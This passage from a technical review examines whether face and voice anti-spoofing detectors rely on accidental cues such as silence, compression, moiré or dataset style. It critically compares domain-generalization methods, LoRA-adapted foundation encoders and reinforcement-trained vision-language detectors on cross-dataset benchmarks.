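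The mean distance between Unseen-Attack networks was 0.54 for live faces and 0.52 for attacks, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14. These figures are hard to interpret because neither study reports how much the heatmaps change when the same network is retrained on the same attacks from a different random start. If retraining alone also produced a distance of about 0.5, the choice of attacks would explain little of the variation. FaceNet was also trained to tell people apart, so it may ignore differences that matter for spotting a spoof.

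The small network also shows how coarse a heatmap can be. Its last convolutional layer has a grid of 28 by 28 cells, and each cell depends on a patch of the picture 38 pixels wide. If moiré stripes were 6.5 pixels apart, about six would fit into one patch, and the heatmap could highlight the patch but not show the stripes.

### Are the heatmaps faithful to the network?

Shadman and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ on a larger detector, a DenseNet-161 fine-tuned on part of CelebA-Spoof. The detector had an APCER of 12.4% and a BPCER of 0.95%. The three methods produced similar heatmaps for two spoof pictures but completely different heatmaps for two live pictures.

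Their own method, Ensemble-CAM, averages the three heatmaps and keeps the top 10% of the values. On one live picture, it highlighted three regions, two of them outside the face. The model may have used a background cue, or the heatmap may be wrong.

To check whether Ensemble-CAM's heatmaps were faithful, the researchers covered everything outside the highlighted region and ran the detector again. If the region contains the evidence the detector used, the detector should remain confident. They repeated this on 4,000 test pictures, and also with random regions of the same size.

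| Region left visible | Average drop in confidence | Pictures whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-CAM | 15.43% | 15.90% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21.21% | 27.05% |
| Random | 26.42% | 26.90% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.75% | 35.33% |
| HiResCAM | 37.08% | 50.58% |

Shadman and colleagues stress that Ensemble-CAM did best, but Grad-CAM, which produces most anti-spoofing heatmaps, did worse than random regions on both measures. Covering pictures according to their HiResCAM heatmaps changed the detector's classification of about half of them, as would happen if its decisions on the covered pictures were unrelated to its original ones.

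The cover itself may have caused some of the changes in this test, because a face image that is 90% covered looks like nothing in the training data. HiResCAM came last, which is odd because its design ties each highlight more closely to what the network uses. Either the heatmaps are unfaithful or this is a poor test of them, and we can't tell which from the figures.

A better check uses a network whose shortcut is already known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in one class of training images. They took clean images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class trained with that cue. They treated a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than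 10% switched for each of the cues.

The researchers tested four heatmap methods, not including Grad-CAM, and all four found the visible tag when the researchers knew to look for it. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. For normal networks that ignored the tag, it was still 0.46 to 0.61, so the methods also raised false alarms. None of them reliably revealed the blur, which is a bad sign for anti-spoofing, where blur is a likely cue.

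Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks using explanations. Participants who had not been told about the cue didn't conclusively reject the faulty networks with any method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect an unknown cue.

### Planting a cue and then swapping it

Adebayo and colleagues planted cues to test explanations, but planted cues can also test a detector directly. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, did this for voice anti-spoofing, which separates human speech from synthetic or converted speech. They took recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset, and compressed them as MP3 files, added white noise, adjusted the loudness, silenced the gaps between words, or applied µ-law encoding, a coarse way of storing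 sound.

In each experiment, they altered every training recording of one class and none of the other. At test time, they altered either the same class or the other class instead. The table gives EERs in per cent for a Gaussian mixture model, a classical statistical detector that had an EER of 7.92% on the original data. It omits their two neural networks because the paper prints identical figures for both, which looks like a copying error.

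| Alteration | Live in training and test | Spoof in training and test | Live in training, spoof in test | Spoof in training, live in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.99 | 97.85 |
| White noise | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Silenced gaps | 2.40 | 0.57 | 81.67 | 90.53 |
| µ-law encoding | 0.41 | 0.38 | 78.79 | 82.02 |
| Loudness | 7.61 | 7.83 | 8.44 | 9.00 |

With MP3 compression or noise as the cue, the detector was almost perfect when the cue stayed with its class and almost always wrong when the cue was switched to the other class. An EER near 100% means that the scores still separate the two classes but rank them in the wrong order. Neither a changed threshold nor a general loss of sound quality can explain this, since a loss of quality would push the EER towards 50%.

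Loudness made little difference, so a cue that separates the classes perfectly isn't enough. The detector must also be sensitive to it.

Shim and colleagues fitted a simple model to the scores, in which d is the ordinary separation between the classes and β is the effect of the cue. The gap between the average live and spoof scores is d + 2β while the cue stays with its class, and d − 2β after the switch. For MP3 compression, d is 0.287 and β is 0.513, so the gap goes from 1.31 to −0.74 and the ranking reverses. For µ-law encoding, the fitted gap after the switch is still positive, at 0.20, even though the measured EER was about 80%. The model therefore captures the direction of the effect better than its size.

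These experiments show that a detector will learn an accidental cue if the training data contain a strong one, but they don't show that detectors trained on the original recordings rely on any of the five cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) extend this work to other biometric tasks.

### Changing a cue only at test time

Researchers can examine what an existing detector has learned by altering the test data without retraining the detector. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, define the conditions for calling the result a shortcut. The cue must correlate with the label in the training data only because of how the dataset was made, and the network's internal features must encode the cue. The alteration must also leave the real evidence of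 spoofing intact.

The researchers suspected that voice detectors relied on the silence around the speech, so they added four seconds of silence before each spoofed recording. All four detectors had a fine-tuned speech model as their first stage. The table shows a detection cost that combines the two kinds of error, where lower is better. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Original cost | Reported relative change | Cost with added silence |
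|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 data | 0.004 | +63.73 | about 0.26 |
| Standard, 2019 and newer data | 0.006 | +15.60 | about 0.10 |
| With silence trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | +0.49 | about 0.30 |
| With silence trimming, 2019 and newer data | 0.261 | −0.22 | about 0.20 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that silence is the dominant shortcut and that trimming it during training stops a detector from relying on it. The standard detectors clearly respond to the silence, but the relative increases in their costs are so large partly because those costs were close to zero to begin with. Even with the added silence, the standard detector trained on both datasets had a lower cost than either detector trained with trimming.

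The alteration may also hide real evidence. The detectors take clips of about 4.04 seconds, so if they keep the start of each recording, four seconds of silence at the start leaves almost no speech. Adding silence at the end avoids that problem, and it still raised the first detector's cost metric to about 0.18, which is better evidence that the silence itself matters.

Rubio and colleagues compared detectors to distinguish the effect of a shortcut from that of changed recording conditions. Added silence affected the standard detectors proportionally far more than the others. Telephone compression raised the detection cost by similar proportions, 81% for a standard detector and 68% for one trained with trimming. They treat a similar loss across detectors as a sign that the recording conditions changed. This is a useful clue, but two detectors could also show similar losses because they share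 a shortcut.

Removing the lowest sound frequencies from both classes made every detector perform worse, which the researchers attribute to the loss of genuine evidence. Filtering a frequency band out of face pictures carries the same risk, because the band may contain skin texture as well as moiré.

### What exists for faces

A brief search found no study that plants a cue in one class of face pictures and then swaps it, as Shim and colleagues did with voices. One may exist, but the best-known claims about bezels, pins and moiré are based on weaker evidence.

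NIST's zoomed-in prints and replays come closest to a removal test, although the zoom also changed the size of the face. *Face De-Spoofing* (2018) splits a spoof picture into an estimated live face and a repetitive noise pattern in order to build a detector. Researchers could use the same split to remove a suspected trace and run another detector on the result.

Each obvious test on faces has a complication.

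| Cue | Possible test | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Screen frame or paper edge | Add a border to live pictures | The border may cover part of the scene |
| Moiré | Add interference stripes to live pictures | Artificial stripes may differ from those of a real screen |
| Background | Exchange backgrounds between live and spoof pictures | Cutting around the head leaves a seam |

A neutral edit would help separate the effect of the cue from the effect of editing the image. Suppose a detector rejects 60 of 100 live faces after researchers add a border. If it also rejects 55 when they instead add a plain patch of the same area, the border itself explains few of the rejections. If it rejects only five with the patch, the detector is probably treating the border as a sign of a spoof.

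## Training on several datasets at once

Researchers try to keep a detector from learning accidental cues by training it on several datasets together, and then test it on one left out of training. They rarely plant or remove cues in face pictures to see what a detector has learned.

### The leave-one-dataset-out protocol

MCIO gives four tests of this kind. In each, researchers train a detector on three of the datasets and test it on the fourth, treating each dataset as one domain. Later papers take this protocol from *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Shao, Lan and colleagues, 2019).

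A cue that predicts the label in three datasets is less likely to be an accident of how one of them was recorded. Suppose one team in five happens to film its attacks in a darker room than its live faces. If the teams work independently, the chance that three given datasets all share this accident is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A network that must use one rule for all three will therefore usually have to rely on a cue other than brightness.

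Fang and Damer's *Face Presentation Attack Detection by Excavating Causal Clues and Adapting Embedding Statistics* (2024) supports this reasoning. After training on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, their detector had an HTER of 19.71% on OULU-NPU. Adding CASIA-FASD to the training data halved the error to 9.87%. CASIA-FASD has fewer than half as many recordings as the other two together, so its different cameras and framing probably helped more than the extra recordings.

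But all four datasets contain only prints and replays, so they aren't independent. Blur from photographing a picture of a face could be a cue in all four, and a detector that relied on it could pass every test and still accept a mask. If resolution distinguishes the training datasets, a network can also learn a separate rule for each of the three, and perhaps none of these rules will fit the fourth.

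### Removing the signs of each dataset

Shao and colleagues used adversarial training. An encoder turns each picture into a list of features. One classifier uses the features to predict "live" or "spoof", while another, the discriminator, uses them to guess which dataset the picture came from. The discriminator learns to guess better, and the encoder learns to make it guess worse. In the simplest version, the encoder minimises

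L_label − λ L_dataset

where λ sets how much hiding the dataset matters. With three equally common datasets, a discriminator that can only guess has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. Supporters of this approach argue that a classifier can't exploit the peculiarities of a dataset if the features no longer contain them.

The 2019 system had a mean HTER of 23.1% on MCIO. In Fang and Damer's comparison, the 2018 depth-and-pulse model had 28.9% and an older binary network 32.1%. But their own baseline reached 17.4% without any method for handling domains. It was a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify everyday photographs and then trained on live/spoof labels from the three datasets. Some of the progress on MCIO since 2019 therefore probably comes from better ordinary networks and pretraining.

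*Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison by keeping the network the same and changing only the training method. The mean HTER was 17.9% with DANN, a standard adversarial method, and 17.2% with plain training. The AUCs were also nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.902 respectively.

Adversarial training can leave a shortcut in place because the discriminator is trained only to tell datasets apart. If the same kind of stand holds up the spoofs in all three datasets, the stand doesn't help the discriminator, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove it. Moiré may have the opposite problem, because its spacing can reveal the dataset, and training would then push the encoder to discard it.

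SSDG uses a milder version of the idea. It mixes the live faces from all the datasets but lets each dataset's spoofs form a separate group, because attacks vary more than live faces do.

### Keeping the datasets apart

Sun and colleagues prefer to keep information about the dataset. They argue that features can look alike across the training datasets and still shift in a new one, because the training data cover few domains. They also think that mixing the datasets leads to misleading comparisons, such as comparing a live face from a low-resolution dataset with a spoof from a high-resolution one.

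An invented example shows how knowing the resolution could help.

| Picture | Sharpness | Resolution | Sharpness minus resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, low-resolution dataset | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spoof, low-resolution dataset | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Live, high-resolution dataset | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Spoof, high-resolution dataset | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Sharpness alone can't separate live faces from spoofs, because the high-resolution spoof is sharper than the low-resolution live face. Subtracting resolution from sharpness separates them, but the classifier can do this only if the features still contain the resolution. An adversarial encoder could do the subtraction itself and pass only the result to the classifier, so removing domain information doesn't necessarily prevent the classifier from separating the two classes.

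In both datasets of the example, going from live to spoof lowers the sharpness by two and leaves the resolution unchanged. Sun and colleagues want this direction to be the same in every dataset. They give each of the three training datasets its own classifier and minimise

L = (1/3) Σ R_e(φ, β_e) + 0.1 L_sep

Here φ is the shared encoder, β_e is the classifier for dataset e, and R_e is its average live/spoof loss. The term L_sep pulls together pictures with the same label from the same dataset and pushes all others away, which produces six clusters.

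From the 20th pass through the data, each classifier also moves slightly towards the one that differs most from it:

β_e ← 0.995 β_e + 0.005 β_farthest

If two classifiers did only this, the gap between them would shrink by 1% per step, to about 37% of its original size after 100 steps. Ordinary training separates them again as long as the datasets need different rules. The encoder therefore has to learn features that let one rule work for all three datasets. This is one way to do invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that make the same classifier optimal in every training domain. At test time, the system averages the classifiers.

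Alignment alone lowered the mean HTER from 17.2% to 15.6%, while separating the clusters alone lowered it only to 17.0%. Using both lowered it to 14.3%.

Sun and colleagues also found that the AUC was higher when the test features were well separated and the line from live to spoof matched the direction of the classifiers. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because both measures come from the test data and are nearly equivalent to measuring how well the classifier works there.

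The method still keeps any cue that works equally well in all the training datasets. For example, if a border appears in 90% of the spoofs and 10% of the live images in every dataset, the three classifiers agree about it perfectly. The method also assumes that similar attacks change a face in similar ways, and Sun and colleagues limit their study to prints and replays. A mask could change the features in a different direction.

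### Varying the artefacts

Another approach is to train the network on more kinds of spoof. In an early example, *Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019), Yang, Luo and colleagues considered the public datasets too small and uniform. They downloaded 5,000 live videos and added 5,000 spoof videos, half recorded from screens and half synthetic. They trained part of their network on this collection before fine-tuning it on a public dataset.

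The extra data lowered the HTER from 31.5% to 18.7% when the network was trained on CASIA-FASD and tested on Replay-Attack, and from 30.9% to 25.0% in the other direction. The network still responded to familiar cues: the area near the tip of the nose in live pictures, and borders, moiré and reflections in spoofs. More varied data apparently made the detector more accurate without stopping it from using attack traces.

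*Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (Cai, Soh and colleagues, 2024) simulates a wider range of effects without extra recordings. Some of the changes could happen to any picture, so the label stays the same. Others imitate a second capture from paper or a screen, so a live picture changed this way is labelled a spoof.

| Simulated effect | How the software imitates it | Label |
|---|---|---|
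| Camera colours | Conversion between 11 colour profiles | unchanged |
| Low resolution | Shrinking and enlarging the picture | unchanged |
| Hand movement | Motion blur | unchanged |
| Reflection in a screen | A faint copy of one of 90 background pictures | spoof |
| Moiré | One of 190 patterns based on 19 screen layouts | spoof |
| Printed dots | Two kinds of halftone pattern | spoof |
| Printer colours | Conversion to ink colours and back | spoof |

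For reflections, moiré and printed dots, the software mixes the face picture I with a pattern B:

I′ = (1 − γ)I + γB

The strength γ varies at random, up to 0.3 for moiré. The effects do not include paper edges or screen frames. The simulated reflection shows a room in the glass of a display, not the bright patch that a lamp makes on glossy paper.

Cai and colleagues warn that a network may come to depend on these artificial traces, and results with a ResNet-18 give this concern some support. Compared with ordinary changes such as rotation and contrast, the simulated artefacts lowered the mean HTER from 19.6% to 17.2% but raised the error on CASIA-FASD from 18.0% to 21.5%.

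Their remedy is a penalty on uneven performance:

L_SARE = Var(R₁, …, R_m)

Each R is the average loss on the spoofs from one dataset or its altered copy, so three training datasets give six values. Losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 have the same mean as three losses of 0.3, but their variance is 0.08 instead of zero.

The penalty acts on differences in loss between datasets, so it doesn't directly target reliance on any one artefact. Cai and colleagues explain that the datasets have no labels for artefact types, although the artificial ones their software adds are known. Because each dataset mixes prints and replays, a detector can rely on one artefact and still have similar losses across datasets. Suppose a detector that relies on moiré has a loss of 1 on every print and 0 on every replay. Prints make up two thirds of the attacks in CASIA-FASD and half of those in OULU-NPU, so its average losses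 on the attacks are 0.67 and 0.5. The variance is only 0.007, even though the detector misses every print. The altered copies add some pressure against relying on moiré, because spoofs with artificial moiré would have a lower loss than the rest.

Adding this penalty and a second term that groups live faces together lowered the ResNet-18's mean HTER further, to 15.1%. Its HTER on CASIA-FASD was still 19.5%, worse than with ordinary changes alone. The choice of network mattered more. ViT-Convpass, a vision transformer with added convolutional layers, had a mean HTER of 11.5% with ordinary changes, 8.9% with simulated artefacts and 7.4% when the two extra terms were added to the simulated artefacts.

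A separate test on OULU-NPU shows what each part contributed for ViT-Convpass.

| Training | HTER (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | 10.74 |
| Simulated artefacts | 8.31 |
| Simulated artefacts and the variance penalty | 7.81 |
| Simulated artefacts and grouped live faces | 7.43 |
| Simulated artefacts and both extra terms | 6.77 |
| Simulated artefacts and ordinary changes, no extra terms | 6.71 |

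The last two results are almost equal, and combining the two kinds of change also did about as well as the full method on CASIA-FASD. The variance penalty may therefore add little once the training images are varied enough.

Cai and colleagues also tried adding live faces, but no spoofs, from SiW and ROSE-Youtu. With ordinary changes, this raised the mean HTER of ViT-Convpass from 11.5% to 16.0%. They suspect class imbalance. The extra pictures may also have created a new shortcut, because every training picture with the look of SiW or ROSE-Youtu was now live. Even the full method did worse with these faces (8.9%) than without them (7.4%).

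A newer method learns its artefacts from real attacks. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing with Patch-based Multi-tasking and Artifact Pattern Conversion*, train a generative network to separate the face in a picture from the traces of spoofing. The network can then add the traces from an attack to a live face, or remove them from a spoof. To keep the face unchanged, the training compares the pictures at half resolution, on the assumption that shrinking removes the traces. That assumption suits fine patterns better than coarse ones. If moiré stripes survived the shrinking, training would encourage the network to treat them as part of the face.

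### Bias towards cameras and people

Fang and Damer treat the capture sensor as the main source of false cues. During training, their method takes the mean and spread of each feature, which reflect a picture's general style, and blends them with those of another picture. It doesn't require labels showing which dataset each picture comes from.

Two blended pictures must have the same label, because the evidence in anti-spoofing is partly stylistic. Blending pictures regardless of label raised the HTER on CASIA-FASD from 14.67% to 19.00%, while blending only within each class lowered it to 12.56%.

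The method also disturbs the features Z at random, for example by setting a fifth of them to zero, to produce an altered version Z̄. It then minimises

L(Y(Z), y) + 2 L(Y(Z) − Y(Z̄), y)

where Y is the prediction and y the correct label. The second term rewards the network when the undisturbed features contribute something towards the right answer that the disturbed ones don't. With both parts, the mean HTER on MCIO fell from 17.4% to 11.6%.

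Fang and Damer describe this as finding the causal factors behind a decision. But the random disturbances don't target the sensor specifically, so the lower error doesn't show that the network stopped relying on it. A plot of the features is somewhat better evidence, because the new method's features clustered more by class and the baseline's more by dataset.

*Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines bias in pretraining on unlabelled faces. SimSiam, a common method of this kind, trains a network to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. On anti-spoofing data, it grouped pictures by person and by dataset instead of by live or spoof. Nothing in this training indicates which similarities matter, and two copies of one picture always show the same person and come from the same camera.

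To reduce the bias towards identity, Liu and colleagues cut each face into four patches, rotate them and average the features of two at a time. A patch with an eye looks different from one with a mouth, but both may show the same trace of printing. The method also matches each picture with similar pictures of other people and from other datasets.

After fine-tuning on labelled data, a ResNet-18 pretrained this way had a mean HTER of 9.3%, compared with 15.4% for SimSiam and 18.4% for pretraining on everyday photographs. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the features contained less information about identity. On OULU-NPU, a face's closest match belonged to the same person 27% of the time with SimSiam's features and 10% with theirs. This is more direct evidence than an error rate, but it doesn't prove that detectors had been using identity to make decisions.

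Adding live faces from the web to this unlabelled pretraining lowered the mean HTER to 8.0%, whereas extra labelled live faces had made Cai and colleagues' detector worse. One possible reason is that a network training without labels can't learn to associate a new camera with the label "live".

### Comparing the methods on MCIO

The next table gives HTERs in per cent. The last row is the frequency-masking method from the discussion of moiré, by Cao and Ma.

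| Method | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2019) | 17.69 | 24.50 | 22.19 | 27.98 | 23.09 |
| Plain ResNet-18 | 15.48 | 14.67 | 22.70 | 16.77 | 17.41 |
| Separate datasets, aligned direction (2023) | 5.95 | 8.78 | 6.58 | 10.00 | 7.83 |
| Unlabelled pretraining (2023) | 7.14 | 11.44 | 6.28 | 12.18 | 9.26 |
| Blended styles and disturbed features (2024) | 8.11 | 11.78 | 16.50 | 9.87 | 11.57 |
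| Simulated artefacts, ResNet-18 (2024) | 8.04 | 19.50 | 20.67 | 12.10 | 15.08 |
| Simulated artefacts, ViT-Convpass (2024) | 4.62 | 7.28 | 10.89 | 6.77 | 7.39 |
| Frequency masking (2025) | 5.95 | 7.33 | 5.45 | 10.88 | 7.40 |

Three methods have mean HTERs between 7.4% and 7.8%, but the ranking depends heavily on when researchers stop training. According to Sun and colleagues, papers commonly report results from the point in training where error on the test dataset was lowest, which nobody could identify for a truly new dataset. When they averaged results over the last ten passes through the training data instead, the mean HTER rose from 7.8% to 14.1% for their own method, from 11.3% to 20.5% for SSDG, and from 10.9% to 28.9% for PatchNet. Plain training had a mean HTER of 17.2%, lower than both SSDG and PatchNet. Sun and colleagues ran these tests themselves, so the rival methods might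 have done better with settings chosen for longer training.

The choice of when to stop training also affects the comparison between aligned directions and simulated artefacts. With a ResNet-18, the aligned method has an error of 7.8% at its best point in training and 14.1% at the end, compared with 15.1% for simulated artefacts. Without a common rule for when to stop, we can't tell which approach is better.

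A low error on MCIO rules out some explanations. As calculated earlier, relying only on moiré would give an HTER of about 25% on OULU-NPU, so a detector with 7% must use something else as well. It also can't depend entirely on a quirk of one training dataset. But it could combine several traces of paper and screens without learning anything about living faces. Liu and colleagues' heatmaps are consistent with this, since they show the detector responding to the cuts in a photo and to the hand holding it.

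Masks are a better test of this because they lack most of those traces. Liu and colleagues' detector, trained on all four MCIO datasets, had an HTER of 0.29% on one mask dataset, 3DMAD, and 27.36% on another, HKBU-MARs.

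## Foundation models and models that explain their verdicts

The four MCIO datasets together contain about 7,000 recordings from a dozen cameras. Developers first train a foundation model on a much larger and more varied general collection, often hundreds of millions of images from the web. Researchers then adapt it to a narrower task such as face anti-spoofing, hoping its features will remain useful when the camera or room changes. But they usually adapt it using the same small datasets and live/spoof labels, so the network can still learn whichever feature separates those recordings most easily.

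### Adapting a large network with a small update

In *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, Lorenz, George and Marcel tested 32 vision encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features. Some, such as CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions. The DINO family learned, without captions or labels, to produce similar features for different views of the same picture. Others learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, or came from multimodal language models, which take both text and images as input.

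The team adapted every encoder by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix. B has only r columns and A only r rows, so their product has the same dimensions as W₀ but far fewer parameters. Lorenz and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 16. B starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained encoder unchanged.

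In CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller encoders, a frozen matrix of this kind has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, and its correction has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288. Correcting two matrices in each of the 12 layers adds about 295,000 trainable weights, equal to 0.3% of the encoder's weights. A linear layer turns the features into a live/spoof score. Cross-entropy trains this layer and the corrections together, so gradient starvation remains possible.

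### Low errors at home, high errors elsewhere

Lorenz and colleagues trained each encoder on one MCIO dataset at a time and tested it on all four, giving four results within a dataset and twelve across datasets. The table shows mean ACERs in per cent for some of the encoders and for three specialist detectors that the team trained in full on the same data.

| Encoder or detector | Same dataset | Other datasets |
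|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (vision part) | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| DINOv2-R-giant | 1.4 | 20.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.3 | 21.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.4 | 23.7 |
| DINOv2-giant | 1.8 | 38.4 |
| InternViT-6B | 0.7 | 39.8 |
| InternViT-300M | 4.6 | 42.6 |
| FLIP-MCL (specialist) | 0.7 | 22.9 |
| FSFM-FAS (specialist) | 4.2 | 37.3 |
| DeepPixBiS (specialist) | 3.4 | 43.1 |

Across all 32 encoders, the mean ACER ranged from 0.3% to 5.2% within a dataset and from 19.8% to 42.6% across datasets. Error within a dataset poorly predicted error across datasets. For example, InternViT-6B did better than DINOv2-R-giant within datasets but had almost twice its error rate across them. Only five encoders beat FLIP-MCL, which starts from CLIP and also uses written descriptions of live and spoof faces.

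Size didn't help much either, even though InternViT-6B has about 60 times as many weights as CLIP ViT-B/32. The kind of pretraining seems to matter more, since five of the seven best encoders are versions of CLIP, including the lightly retrained one in LLaVA-NeXT. But SigLIP also learned from captions, and from far more pictures than CLIP, yet its two versions had cross-dataset errors of 33.2% and 34.4%.

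Lorenz and colleagues conclude that pretraining on web-scale data is necessary but not sufficient for good transfer. All eight encoders pretrained only on ImageNet, a collection of up to 14 million labelled photographs, rank in the lower half. Lorenz and colleagues place them all in the bottom third, but their table ranks one 18th of 32. These encoders were also trained differently from the others, so the number of pictures may not explain their lower ranking.

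Some of the differences between encoders may be due to chance. DINOv2-R is DINOv2 with registers, which are extra slots where the network can store information about the whole picture. With registers, the cross-dataset error fell from 38.4% to 20.4% in the giant version but rose from 32.3% to 36.1% in the base version. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know how much of the giant version's 18-point drop comes from the registers.

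The choice of training dataset mattered as much as the encoder. CLIP ViT-B/32 had a mean cross-dataset ACER of about 10% after training on Replay-Attack and about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD, although its errors within those datasets were only 0.2% and 0.8%. The two averages cover different test sets, because each leaves out the training dataset. Dataset size can't fully explain the difference. OULU-NPU has four times as many recordings as Replay-Attack, yet the figures imply an average ACER of about 22% for training on OULU-NPU or CASIA-FASD.

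### Features that still show the dataset

The team drew t-SNE plots of three of the best encoders, before and after adaptation, to see what they had learned. A t-SNE plot reduces each picture's features to a point on a flat map designed to keep similar pictures close together. Even after adaptation, pictures clustered mainly by dataset rather than by whether they were live or spoof. Lorenz and colleagues argue that this clustering explains the poor transfer and makes a threshold set on one dataset unlikely to suit another.

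The plots show that information about the dataset remains in the features, but not that the classifier uses it. The method of aligned directions, for example, is designed to keep dataset clusters and still transfers better than plain training. All three plotted encoders transferred comparatively well, so the plots can't show whether the encoders that transferred badly cluster more strongly.

The error rates are similarly hard to interpret, because without AUCs we can't tell how much of the error comes from a badly placed threshold. The study does show that web-scale pretraining plus a light adaptation to one dataset isn't enough. It doesn't identify the shortcut, if there is one, and because the data include only prints and replays, it can't show how the encoders would handle masks.

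### Asking a language model directly

Lorenz and colleagues also gave each test picture to nine complete vision-language models that had no anti-spoofing training, and asked for an authenticity score between 0 and 1. Mean ACERs ranged from 35.3% for InternVL3-14B to 50.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The latter's error was exactly 50.0% on every dataset, as it would be if the model gave nearly every picture the same score.

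The averages don't show how much results differed between datasets. InternVL3-14B had an ACER of 14.4% on CASIA-FASD and 48.8% on Replay-Attack. Some of the photos in CASIA-FASD are bent or have holes cut in them, and a general model may recognise these as odd objects. Replay-Attack gives a model less to recognise, because its pictures are small and its spoofs show no edges. The test used a single prompt and models of at most 32 billion parameters, with weights reduced to four bits, so it is weak evidence of what larger models can do.

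One of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a mean ACER of 49.5% on MCIO but did better in another test. *Exploring Task-Solving Paradigm for Generalized Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing via Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports HTERs of 27.7% on HQ-WMCA and 29.9% on SiW-Mv2, a revised SiW-M with 14 attack types. The model rejected almost no live faces there but accepted more than half of the attacks. The two tests used different prompts and different attacks, and a mannequin head is easier to describe in words than the faint texture of a replay.

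### Rewarding the right answer

Jiang and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. Here it wrote six different answers for each picture, each with its reasoning and a verdict, and a program gave every answer a reward r. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same picture:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

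Answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

An answer earns 1 point for the required format and 1 for the correct label. Longer reasoning adds up to 1 more point if the label is correct and subtracts up to 1 if it is wrong. A correct answer with reasoning of half the maximum length earns 2.5 points, and one of full length earns 3. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so an extra paragraph about moiré that isn't in the picture earns as much as an accurate one of the same length.

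The team trained on either CeFA or CASIA-SURF, a dataset of flat and cut prints, and tested on datasets with many attack types that were not in the training data. The table gives HTERs in per cent. The last column shows the best earlier detector in each test, which was FLIP in the first three and FoundPAD, another adaptation of CLIP, in the fourth.

| Trained on | Tested on | No training | Supervised | Reinforcement | Best earlier detector |
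|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeFA | HQ-WMCA | 27.67 | 30.61 | 15.75 | 19.32 |
| CeFA | SiW-Mv2 | 29.90 | 9.76 | 8.89 | 22.65 |
| CASIA-SURF | HQ-WMCA | 27.67 | 25.44 | 16.48 | 20.14 |
| CASIA-SURF | SiW-Mv2 | 29.90 | 28.85 | 9.74 | 13.58 |

Jiang and colleagues argue that supervised training makes a model memorise patterns while reinforcement learning teaches it to solve the task. Three of the four tests fit that account, but in the second test the two methods were less than a percentage point apart. The detector's performance still depended on which attacks it had seen. Its errors on replays and wigs changed considerably with the training dataset, and only CeFA contains either attack. On HQ-WMCA, it accepted about a quarter of all attacks.

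Removing the length reward raised the HTER in the first test from 15.75% to 20.83%. Longer reasoning may therefore have helped, but the team shows only selected examples of the reasoning and doesn't measure whether it was true.

### Rewarding the use of tools

*From Intuition to Investigation* introduces TAR-FAS, the tool-using detector mentioned earlier. It first gives a quick verdict, then calls its tools, including one that enlarges part of the picture, and gives a second verdict.

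The model learned this way of working from about 16,000 examples written by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave Gemini the true type of each picture as a hint and told it to reach the matching verdict without mentioning the hint. Gemini also received estimates, produced by small networks, of how likely each tool's output was to contain traces of a spoof. Human checkers then looked for contradictions between the analysis and the conclusion. Gemini therefore wrote each explanation to support an answer it had already been given. A model that imitates these explanations learns which evidence usually accompanies a verdict, which isn't the same as learning to reach the verdict from the evidence.

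The next training stage used reinforcement learning, with a bonus for using different tools. If the first and final verdicts are both correct, an answer scores 0.60 without tools and 0.84 with three different ones. The bonus requires a correct final verdict, but not a correct reading of the tools' output.

After training only on CelebA-Spoof, TAR-FAS had a mean HTER of 7.54% and a mean AUC of 0.967 on 11 other datasets. I-FAS, an earlier language-model detector that writes one-sentence explanations, had a mean HTER of 11.30%. The HTER of TAR-FAS again varied widely between datasets, from 0% on CASIA-FASD to 14.45% on OULU-NPU and 17.97% on HiFiMask, a collection of realistic masks.

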